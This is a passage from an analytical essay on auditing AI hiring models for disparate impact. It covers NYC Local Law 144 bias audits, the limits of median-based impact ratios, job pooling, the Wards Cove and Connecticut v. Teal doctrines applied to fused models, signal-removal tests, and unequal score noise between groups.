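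Whether a fused model falls under the law depends partly on how the employer uses it. The rule covers a score if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A single fused score that decides who advances is clearly covered. Coverage is less clear if a recruiter receives separate CV, text and interview scores and weighs them equally. The rule excludes software that only transcribes an interview, so a speech recognizer needs no audit of its own, even though its mistakes can lower the final score.

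The race and sex categories come from the EEO-1 form, on which large employers report the makeup of their workforces to the EEOC. The Trump administration is seeking to end that requirement, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The city could keep the same categories but might have to write them into its own rule.

### What a median test misses

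The scoring rate is the selection rate an employer would have if it advanced the top half of all applicants. With two equally large groups and the 0.2 gap used above, 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. That ratio stays the same whether an employer advances almost everyone or only the top 5 percent, although the actual ratio at 5 percent would be 0.66.

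The median can miss even more when one group's scores are more spread out. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, considered two groups whose scores both average 50 but have different standard deviations. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, half of each group scores above the median, so the scoring-rate ratio is 1. But at a cutoff of 60, about 5 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second pass, a ratio of 0.20. At a cutoff of 40, the second group does worse, with 76 percent passing compared with 95 percent of the first. A model that measures one group less precisely than another can produce this difference in spread.

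Filippi and colleagues also tested the median on real scores. A recruitment company had trained ten models that scored applicants from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cutoff. The researchers had sex or ethnicity data for 77,460 applicants, and checked each model once by sex and once by ethnicity. In 16 of these 20 comparisons, the median and the real cutoff led to the same result under the four-fifths rule for every group. In the other four, at least one group passed on one measure and failed on the other:

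| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Predictor 3 | Two or more races | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more races | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The first disagreement is trivial, since both ratios are close to 0.8. The other three are substantial, and in one of them the median indicated a problem that the real cutoff did not. This company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where the researchers expected the two measures to agree. An employer that interviews only its best few applicants uses a cutoff much farther from the median, so the two measures could differ more.

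The researchers propose two replacements: the average impact ratio over every possible cutoff, and the share of possible cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both take more of the distribution into account, but an average can hide a failing ratio at the cutoff the company uses. For Predictor 3, the average ratio for applicants of two or more races was 0.83, which would pass, but the ratio at the company's real cutoff failed. Filippi and colleagues accept that when an auditor knows the cutoff, it is better to test that cutoff directly.

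An audit should therefore report the impact ratio, and the number of people selected, at every cutoff that employers use. If an employer's recruiters work down a ranked list, the auditor can report the ratio at the points where they have usually stopped. If an employer has not yet chosen a cutoff, a curve showing the ratio at every possible cutoff is also useful.

### What the published audits contain

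For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. This does not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool because a person has enough influence over their decisions. Two employers using the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit.

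This freedom also makes the published results look better than those of hiring software in general. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, but an employer with a poor result had good reasons not to publish it. The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of audits, with 116 from 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained about 30 ratios each on average, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

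Many of the audits reveal little about any particular employer. The city's rule lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributes its own records, but the rule sets no minimum amount. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports on Hirevue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. They could not identify the job in 62 percent of the audits. About 16 percent of the reports used "test data", which the rule allows when there are too few real records. Some of those auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits contain no information about how the tool treats real people.

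Missing demographic data is the most common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The rule requires auditors to publish the number of unknowns but to leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *N* applicants from a group applied, *S* of them were successful, and the race of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate *s* lies within these limits:

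$$\frac{S}{N+x} \leq s \leq \frac{S+x}{N+x}$$

The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that all applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. For example, if a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.90. If the race of another 50 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 45/150, or 30 percent, which would lower the ratio to 0.60 if the white rate stayed the same.

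By this method, 70 percent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers admit the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the unknowns had the same racial and sex makeup as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent. An employer can narrow the range further because it knows how many of the unknown applicants passed. If 24 of the 50 did, the worst case is that the 26 who failed were all Black, which gives a selection rate of 45/126 for Black applicants and a ratio of 0.71.

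The state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, one of the main firms that conduct bias audits. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

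### Pooling jobs can hide a gap or create one

An auditor also has to decide which applicants to compare with one another. In the rule's résumé example, the vendor supplies records from multiple employers and the auditor puts them all into one table. Combining different jobs in this way can hide a large gap, as these invented figures show:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
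|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.83 |
| Both together | 150 of 300 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.00 |

A higher selection rate at the warehouse does not help a Black applicant for the finance job. Pooling jobs can also produce a gap that exists in no single job. If the selection rate is 80 percent for every group in one job and 20 percent for every group in another, a group that applies mostly for the second job will have a lower overall rate than a group that applies mostly for the first.

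Bommasani and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on real decisions. Their data covered 4.2 million applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics's researchers had earlier reported that the combined results raised no concern under federal standards. The new study confirmed this, with pooled ratios of 0.90 for Black applicants, 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants.

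The researchers then applied their two-part test to each position separately, since the Guidelines call for adverse-impact records job by job.

| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact, uncorrected | With adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications to those positions (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
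| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is needed because anyone who runs hundreds of significance tests will get some positive results by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which applies a stricter threshold so that on average no more than about 5 percent of the positive results are false. This suits a study of a whole vendor, but an applicant who sues over one job has not run hundreds of tests, and the researchers accept that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement.

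About a tenth of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants, but those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, a quarter of their total. Part of the difference is probably statistical, because a disparity reaches significance more easily when a position has more applicants, so the positions that fail the test tend to be large. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the failing positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

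Grouping the positions by occupation still hid failures in individual positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, yet 17 percent of the positions failed after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation group that failed overall, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The researchers could test no more than ten positions there for either Black or Asian applicants.

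Adverse impact affected more applications when groups were defined by both race and sex. About 44 percent of applications from Black women, and 35 percent of those from Black men, went to positions with an adverse impact on that combined group. Black women and Black men had similar recommendation rates, 53 and 52 percent, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the models treated Black women much worse than Black men. Dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest group's rate, which lowers the other groups' ratios. Adverse impact was rare when applicants were compared by sex alone, occurring against women at 1.8 percent of positions and against men at 0.1 percent.

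### How far the pymetrics results reach

Pymetrics scored people on online games, so these percentages are not estimates for models that use CVs, text or video. Pooling jobs can hide gaps with any vendor's models, but the hidden gaps could be larger or smaller for a model that combines these inputs. The study also did not independently measure whether the applicants were qualified or the models valid, so it bears on the first step of a disparate-impact case but does not settle the employer's defense.

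Race is missing for about 60 percent of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the analysis for Black applicants. They expect that they underestimated total adverse impact. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction because employers that collect data on race may differ from those that don't.

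Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. Among those whose country is known, about 35 percent were American, and the most common city was London. The study applies an American standard to all of them, so some of the positions that failed may have no connection to Title VII.

Even with these limits, the results weaken the case for relying on a vendor's own checks. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact. But a model that avoids adverse impact on the vendor's test data can still cause it among applicants for a particular job.

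The study also found that the same people were rejected repeatedly more often than chance would explain, a harm that impact ratios don't measure. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so the same unfavorable results could count against an applicant at more than one employer.

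Many jobs have too few applicants to give a reliable result when each job is tested separately. Section 4D partly solves this by allowing results from elsewhere, but only for procedures used "in the same manner in similar circumstances". By that reasoning, an auditor could combine two employers' records if both used the same version of a model and the same cutoff for similar jobs. New York's rule requires only that they used the same tool. Where jobs differ, the auditor can calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps, so that differences in where people applied don't distort the result. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged across positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, compared with 0.90 in the pooled data.

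## Whether the fused model or each signal is the practice tested

Even after an auditor has chosen a job and a cutoff, a model's combined score, video score and text score may each have a different impact ratio. In the worked example below, the combined score passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.87, but the video score alone fails with a ratio of 0.69. Which ratio matters in court depends on what the law treats as the employer's practice. The Supreme Court has settled this for tests that applicants must pass before they can go further, but not for a signal that a model blends into a single score.

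### The duty to identify a particular practice

Plaintiffs' duty to identify a specific practice comes largely from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), though Congress overturned the case's ruling on the burden of proof two years later. Two companies ran salmon canneries in Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the jobs on the cannery line, and white workers filled most of the others, nearly all of which paid more. The cannery workers blamed several practices together for this division, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and a preference for rehiring past employees, and relied on a single comparison between the two sets of jobs.

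The Court held that the workers had to show that each practice they challenged had a significantly disparate impact. Justice White wrote for the majority that employers would otherwise be liable for imbalances with innocent causes. He thought plaintiffs could meet this burden because they can demand an employer's records before trial, and because the Uniform Guidelines tell employers to keep figures on individual components when overall selection rates differ significantly. Justice Blackmun wrote in dissent that such proof would be impossible in that case.

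In 1991 Congress kept the requirement that a plaintiff show that each particular practice she challenges causes a disparate impact, but added an exception (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i)). The Office of Legal Counsel now reads the requirement strictly. Under the exception, if the plaintiff can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may analyze the whole process as one practice. Under the next clause, an employer that demonstrates that a specific practice does not cause the disparate impact need not prove that the practice is a business necessity.

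The statute does not define what makes elements inseparable, but Congress named one memorandum, in the *Congressional Record* of October 25, 1991, as the only legislative history that courts may use on this point. Its example is the height and weight minimums for prison guards in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which together were supposed to measure strength. According to the memorandum, a court may treat such functionally integrated requirements as one practice. Height and weight are easy to separate, so the example suggests that inseparability depends on whether the elements serve one purpose, and not only on whether an expert can separate them. A plaintiff could argue that a fused model is also one practice, because its signals together estimate one quality, suitability for the job.

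### The bottom line and *Connecticut v. Teal*

Under *Wards Cove*, plaintiffs cannot rely on an unfair overall result without identifying its cause. Employers have tried the reverse argument, that a fair overall result excuses an unfair component. When the federal agencies adopted the Guidelines, their preamble in the Federal Register (1978) set out the view that a process with no overall adverse impact involves no violation, however one component operates, and noted that employee representatives disagreed.

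In section 4C of the Guidelines, the EEOC and the other agencies adopted a compromise known as the "bottom line". If the total selection process for a job has an adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each component. If the total process has none, the agencies usually won't expect that evaluation or take enforcement action over a single component, including one part of a multipart procedure. The exceptions are procedures that keep employees in jobs to which past discrimination had assigned them, and those that courts have found unrelated to similar jobs, such as height requirements. The bottom-line concept, which the agencies said in 1979 "is not a rule of law", is a policy about which cases they will bring.

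The leading case on the bottom line is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked provisionally as supervisors for almost two years, but failed the written exam required to keep the job permanently. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 (54 percent) passed, compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80 percent), for an impact ratio of 0.68. According to a footnote in the opinion on FindLaw, the state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the disparity.

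About a month before trial, the state filled the permanent posts from the list of those who had passed, using past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. The appeals court found that the state had also used an affirmative-action program, which the state disputed. The state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates, or 42 percent of the Black candidates who had passed and 17 percent of the white ones. Those promoted made up 22.9 percent of the Black candidates who had started the process and 13.5 percent of the white ones, so the later stage more than offset the disparity in test results. The state argued that this result was a complete defense.

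The Court rejected the defense five to four. Justice Brennan, for the majority, relied on a provision of Title VII that bars employers from classifying applicants in ways that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The four plaintiffs had a right to compete on job-related criteria, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. The state therefore had to show that the test measured skills the job required.

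In *Connecticut v. Teal*, Justice Powell wrote for the four dissenters that the majority had confused two theories of discrimination. He argued that a plaintiff who proves discrimination with group figures can't then stop the employer from answering with group figures. His last footnote pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by combining the test result with other factors in one overall decision. Even on the majority's reasoning, the employer would then be liable only if its actual hiring decisions had a disparate impact. He thought the Court could hardly have meant to encourage this. The footnote fairly closely describes late fusion, which was first sold to employers decades later, but it doesn't bind courts because it is part of a dissent.

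### When the video score is a hurdle

Some employers could use software to reject applicants on the recorded interview before anyone reads the CV. *Teal* fits this arrangement well. An applicant who fails the video stage is eliminated, as the four supervisors in that case were. If the stage has a disparate impact, the employer has to justify it and cannot answer her claim by showing that it hired enough other people from her group. The Court was considering a written test, but its reasoning does not depend on the format.

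The reasoning in *Teal* also applies to a fused score with a cutoff. If applicants below the cutoff never reach a recruiter, the whole model is a pass-fail stage, and balanced hiring at the end is no defense to a claim about that stage. This is the safest conclusion *Teal* supports about fused models, whether they use early or late fusion, but it leaves open whether a court should examine the individual signals within the score.

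### When other scores can offset the video

Suppose an employer uses a late-fusion model, which scores each signal separately before combining them, and weights text at 0.7 and video at 0.3. Two groups of applicants have the same average text score, but one group's average video score is 0.4 lower than the other's. Within each group, the two scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

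The gap in the fused score is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Because the two signals are independent, the standard deviation of the fused score is

$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.76$$

Dividing 0.12 by 0.76 gives a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations, much smaller than the 0.4 in the video score. If the employer advances half of the higher-scoring group, it advances 43.7 percent of the other group, a ratio of 0.87. Using the video score alone, it would advance 34.5 percent of the other group, a ratio of 0.69.

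| Higher-scoring group selected | Ratio, video alone | Ratio, fused score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The fused score passes the four-fifths rule as long as the employer selects at least about 22 percent of the higher-scoring group. In that case, the agencies would not normally ask about the video under section 4C. If the employer selects a smaller share, it should evaluate each component for adverse impact, and the video's impact would be immediately obvious.

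A fused score also selects different applicants than a hurdle does. If the employer used video as a hurdle that half of the higher-scoring group passed, and then took those with above-average text scores, it would select 25 percent of that group and 17 percent of the other. The ratio would still be 0.69, as it was after the video stage, because the text stage passes both groups at the same rate. A fused score that selects 25 percent of the higher-scoring group gives a ratio of 0.81.

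It is unclear whether a plaintiff could challenge the video component when the fused score has no disparate impact. The employer could point out that the *Teal* majority repeatedly described the test in that case as a pass-fail barrier, while a low video score in this model bars nobody because a strong text score can outweigh it. The *Yale Law Journal* note *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990) similarly argues that *Teal* should not govern processes that use several measures together, because they do not create the same impression of unfairness as a test that ends an applicant's chances. Section 3B of the Guidelines also allows employers to combine procedures into a significantly more valid one, if the combination complies with the Guidelines.

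Another problem with the plaintiff's evidence is that the video has no selection rate, because no employer in this example selects anyone by video alone. The ratios in the middle column come from hypothetical cutoffs, and an expert could get anything from 0.90 to 0.46 by choosing the cutoff. The average gap of 0.4 standard deviations doesn't depend on a cutoff, but it is a difference in scores rather than in selection.

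The plaintiff's best answer relies on the majority's concern for individuals. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the employer advances everyone whose fused score is above the higher-scoring group's average. Using the text alone with the same kind of cutoff would have advanced 500 from each group. In the lower-scoring group, the fused score rejects about 100 people who would have passed on their text and advances about 38 who would have failed. In the higher-scoring group, adding the video rejects 64 people who would have passed and advances 64 who would have failed. If the video measures nothing relevant to the job, 100 members of the lower-scoring group lost an opportunity because of it, and an overall ratio of 0.87, though above four-fifths, does not make up for that loss. The employer's reading would also let a company avoid justifying a useless test by combining it with a good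 one.

A component's weight is by itself a poor measure of its influence, because a component whose scores vary little has little effect on the ranking whatever its weight. An employer may still argue that the video's weight of 0.3 is too small to matter. In this example, with half of the higher-scoring group selected, that weight would have to exceed about 0.45 before the fused ratio fell below 0.8. But if the text scores had only half the spread, the fused ratio would be 0.79 with the same weights.

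Both positions are inferences from *Teal*, which did not involve scores that offset one another. The employer's position is closer to the opinion's wording, and the group-based logic of disparate impact supports it, so a challenge to the video score alone would be difficult if the fused score has no disparate impact. If the fused score does have one, the employer loses most of this argument, and the plaintiff can use the separate video scores in the employer's records to look for the source.

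### When the model has no separate video score

An early-fusion model produces only a final score. A plaintiff who finds a disparate impact in that score has two ways to treat the model as a single practice. She can call the score the particular practice, just as a court can examine the total on a written exam without examining each question. Or she can rely on the statutory exception and demonstrate that the signals are inseparable, because the effect of an interview pause on the score depends on the candidate's CV.

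An employer would answer that, under the statute, the signals need only be separable "for analysis", even if they operate together. Engineers can blank out the video or train a model without it, and plaintiffs can ask for access to the software before trial, much as the Court in *Wards Cove* expected them to ask for hiring records. If the court agrees that the signals are separable, the plaintiff has to identify which one caused the gap. The employer's argument is weaker if it or its vendor has kept only the final scores or refuses to hand over the model. It is also weaker if the employer says its signals are too entangled to report separately, because that helps the plaintiff show that they can't be separated for analysis.

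The two sides would swap positions if the overall result were fair. The plaintiff would then want to isolate the video, and the employer would want the court to treat the model as indivisible. The choice also affects the defense. An employer defending the whole model has to show that the final score is job related, and a useful text score could make it so even if the video score is useless. If the video is the practice, the employer has to show that the video score itself is job related.

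*Mobley v. Workday* gives some support to treating an algorithm as one practice. The plaintiff, a job-seeker, alleges that Workday's applicant recommendation system has a disparate impact by race, age and disability. On May 16, 2025, a federal court in California conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action. According to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace, the court agreed that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of the system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday had objected that the tools' effects could vary between employers, but the court did not think this ruled out collective treatment.

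The ruling mainly shows that a judge can treat a scoring system as one policy even though it contains several tools and serves many clients. It does not decide the separability question. The court was deciding whether applicants could proceed together, not whether the system had caused a disparate impact, and the certified claims concern age, which section 2000e-2(k) does not cover.

Kim and Eisler (2026, *Stanford Law Review Online*) connect the particular-practice rule with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the plaintiffs could not identify a sufficiently uniform practice behind 1.5 million claims. Walmart had left the decisions in that case largely to local managers, whereas a model that scores every applicant the same way would be much easier to describe as uniform. Kim and Eisler also cite a 2025 article by Landyn Rookard suggesting that advanced machine-learning systems may inherently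 be black boxes. If that is true of a particular model, it helps a plaintiff who needs to prove that the model's elements are inseparable, but makes it harder for her to prove that one of them caused the disparity.

### Removing a signal to test causation

An expert can test a signal's effect by removing it and recalculating the selection rates. The simplest method is rescoring, which keeps the existing model and removes one input. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, this means ranking applicants on their text scores alone. The impact ratio then becomes 1.00 at every cutoff, including those where it was 0.87 or less, because the text scores have no group gap. This is strong evidence that the video causes the whole disparity.

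If the expert removes the text instead, the ratio falls to 0.69, although the text treats both groups identically. The text had been diluting the gap in the video. A change in the ratio therefore shows that a signal affects the result, but the expert has to check the direction of the change and what the remaining signals do before attributing the disparity to that signal. She should also keep the number of people selected the same because, as the previous section showed, a different cutoff can change the ratio on its own.

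Rescoring is less reliable with early fusion. The model requires video features as input, so the expert has to substitute something for them, such as zeros, the average applicant's values or features from another person's recording. Such combinations may never have appeared in the training data, and the scores can shift for reasons unrelated to the video's contribution. If different substitutes produce different impact ratios, none of those ratios clearly shows the effect of the video.

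Retraining avoids these artificial inputs by building a new model from the same data without the video. But the new model will rely more on the CV and text. If recruiters' ratings in the training data were lower for one group, and word choice also reveals group membership, the new model can learn the same gap from the text. Retraining shows what the employer might have used instead, so it is more relevant to whether there was a less discriminatory alternative than to what caused the gap in the existing model.

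Removal tests become ambiguous when signals interact or carry the same information. Suppose a model uses employment gaps in the CV and long pauses in the video. Of the 100 applicants in each of two groups, 10 in the first and 40 in the second have both features, and the rest have neither. A "both" version of the model rejects only applicants with both features, while an "either" version rejects anyone with at least one. On these applicants, the two versions make the same decisions, selecting 90 people from the first group and 60 from the second.

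| Signals the model uses | Ratio, "both" version | Ratio, "either" version |
|---|---|---|
| CV and video | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CV only | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Video only | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two versions make the same decision about every applicant, but removing one signal at a time gives opposite results. In the "both" version, removing either signal eliminates the gap, so each appears responsible for all of it. In the "either" version, removing one signal changes nothing because the other still rejects the same people, so neither appears responsible.

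The Shapley value, a common way to divide responsibility, averages the effect of adding a signal over every order in which the signals could be added. In both versions, it assigns half the gap to the CV and half to the video. That is a reasonable way to divide the gap, but an employer deciding what to change can't see from it that dropping the video would eliminate the disparity in one version and leave it unchanged in the other.

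In the "either" version, the employer could also use the statute's rebuttal to show that removing the video leaves the ratio at 0.67, show the same for the CV, and claim that neither practice causes the disparate impact. Accepting both showings would excuse a model that rejects one group four times as often. A court could avoid this by treating the overlapping signals as one practice. That would be a sensible use of the exception, but the plaintiff would still have to persuade the judge that it applies.

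An expert should test the signals in combination as well as remove them one at a time. A model that uses a CV, a text answer and a video has only seven versions with at least one signal, so the work is manageable if the parties have the model and the data. If the video has much the same effect in every combination, the plaintiff has good evidence against the video itself. If its effect appears or disappears depending on the other signals, she has a better case for challenging the whole score.

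## Unequal score errors behind equal selection rates

An expert can remove signals from a model to find out what caused a gap in selection rates, but only if there is a gap. A model can select two groups at nearly the same rate and still be much worse at recognizing the qualified people in one of them. Suppose that 100 people from each group apply, and that 50 in each group are qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
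|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| All applicants selected | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below. The impact ratio is 0.90, and the gap in selection rates is far from statistically significant (*z* = 0.7). But the model selects 90 percent of the qualified applicants in group A and only 56 percent of those in group B. Group B's selection rate looks normal because the model also selects 17 unqualified people from the group, which largely offsets the 22 qualified people it misses. A random draw of 45 people from group B would include 22 or 23 qualified people on average, and the model's 45 selections include 28. The same significance test on qualified applicants alone gives a *z* of 3.8.

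*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists selection rate among the measures that ignore whether decisions were correct and can hide differences in error. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) points out that even a model that scores everyone at random passes any test of this kind. Real products can come close to that. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI résumé-screening platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Unlike those platforms, which assessed everyone poorly, the model in the table is inaccurate mainly for group B.

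### Four differences that are easy to confuse

Two groups' scores can differ in their mean, their bias, the size of their errors, and the wrong decisions that follow. Let *p* be the score that the model gives an applicant and *y* the value it was meant to estimate, so that the score error is *p* − *y*. For a group of *n* applicants, the bias is the average error with its sign, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average error without it:

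$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i - y_i|$$

A group's mean score equals its mean true value plus its bias. A gap in mean scores can therefore come from bias, from a real difference between the applicants, or from both. If more applicants in one group hold a license that the job requires, that group's mean score may be higher even if the model makes no errors.

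Bias can also be zero when the errors are large. If a model scores one applicant 0.2 too high and another 0.2 too low, the bias is 0 and the MAE is 0.2. An auditor who checked only each group's bias would miss a difference in MAE between groups.

Decision errors also depend on the cutoff. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants the model selects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it selects. With a cutoff of 0.60, an applicant who deserves 0.90 and gets 0.70 still passes, while one who deserves 0.62 and gets 0.58 fails, even though the second error is a fifth as large. A group with many applicants near the cutoff can therefore receive more wrong decisions than a group with a larger MAE.

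If a proportion *π* of a group is qualified, its selection rate is

$$s = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

The selection rate for group A in the table is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.50, and for group B it is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.34, or 0.45. Many pairs of TPR and FPR give the same selection rate, so the selection rate alone doesn't determine the error rates.

Psychologists call a difference in predictive accuracy between groups "differential validity", and some count it as a form of bias even when neither group's average score is too high or too low.

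### When one group's scores are noisier

A model's scores can be less accurate for one group without tending to underrate that group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a selection process in which two groups have the same true quality but the employer's estimates contain more random error for one of them. The following example uses this setup with new numbers.

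True quality is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each applicant's score is her true quality plus a normally distributed error with a mean of 0, so the scores are unbiased and have the same mean in both groups. The error's standard deviation, *σ*, is 0.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, perhaps because the software handles group B's recordings badly. The mean absolute error (MAE) is about 0.80*σ*, which gives 0.40 for group A and 0.80 for group B.

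If the employer sets the cutoff at 0, it selects half of each group and the impact ratio is exactly 1. The share of above-average applicants whom it selects is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(1/\sigma)}{\pi}$$

where *π* is now the usual constant, 3.14. This comes to 85 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B. One in four of group B's above-average applicants fails, compared with about one in seven of group A's, and a comparison of selection rates shows no difference between the groups.

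If the employer raises the cutoff to 1, it selects 18.6 percent of group A and 24.0 percent of group B. The ratio is 0.77, so group A now falls below four-fifths even though the model measures it better. Noise spreads scores out, and it lifts more middling applicants above a high cutoff than it drops excellent applicants below it, because there are many more middling applicants. Emelianov and colleagues prove that the group with noisier scores is selected at a higher rate whenever the employer selects fewer than half of all applicants on unadjusted scores, and at a lower rate when it selects more than half. Unequal spread had the same effect in the earlier example of two groups that both averaged 50, but here the difference in spread comes from noise alone.

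Although group B has a higher selection rate overall, the employer selects 68 percent of its applicants whose true quality is above 1, compared with 78 percent in group A. Among the applicants the employer selects, 45 percent of those from group B have a true quality above 1, compared with 67 percent of those from group A.

### What happens if the model allows for the noise

A statistician who knew that group B's scores were noisier would trust them less. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the standard formula, which economists had used to explain differences in pay. If a group's average quality is *m* and an applicant scores *x*, the best estimate of her quality is

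$$\hat{q} = (1-r)\,m + r\,x$$

where *r* is the reliability of the score, or the proportion of its variance that reflects true quality. Here *r* is 1/(1 + *σ*²), which is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. A score of 2 therefore shrinks to 1.6 for an applicant from group A and to 1.0 for one from group B.

With the same cutoff of 1, the employer now selects 13.2 percent of group A and 7.9 percent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.60, and this time group B is below four-fifths. In the table, a qualified applicant is one whose true quality is above the cutoff:

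| Scores | Cutoff | Selected, A and B | Impact ratio | Group below four-fifths | TPR, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0 | 50.0% and 50.0% | 1.00 | Neither | 85% and 75% |
| Unadjusted | 1 | 18.6% and 24.0% | 0.77 | A | 78% and 68% |
| Shrunk | 1 | 13.2% and 7.9% | 0.60 | B | 64% and 33% |

The four-fifths rule gives three different results, while the true positive rate is lower for group B every time. The table also shows why MAE and decision errors need separate checks. Shrinking lowers the MAE to 0.36 for group A and 0.56 for group B, halving the gap. But the gap in true positive rates roughly triples, because shrunken estimates rarely reach a high cutoff. An outstanding applicant with a true quality of 2 has a 93 percent chance of selection in group A and a 50 percent chance in group B.

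Part of the drop in the last row occurs because shrinking makes a score of 1 harder for everyone to reach. An employer that always takes the top fifth of applicants avoids this problem. If the groups are equally large, it would select about 17 percent of group A and 23 percent of group B on unadjusted scores. On shrunk scores the two rates swap, so the ratio is still 0.76 but group B is selected less often.

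The average true quality of the people selected would be 1.10 with unadjusted scores, 1.13 with shrunk scores, and 1.12 if the top fifth of each group were selected separately. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in their model, selecting groups at equal rates always gives higher average quality than using unadjusted scores that select them at unequal rates. An employer could not simply take the top fifth of each group, because Title VII bans different cutoffs by race or sex.

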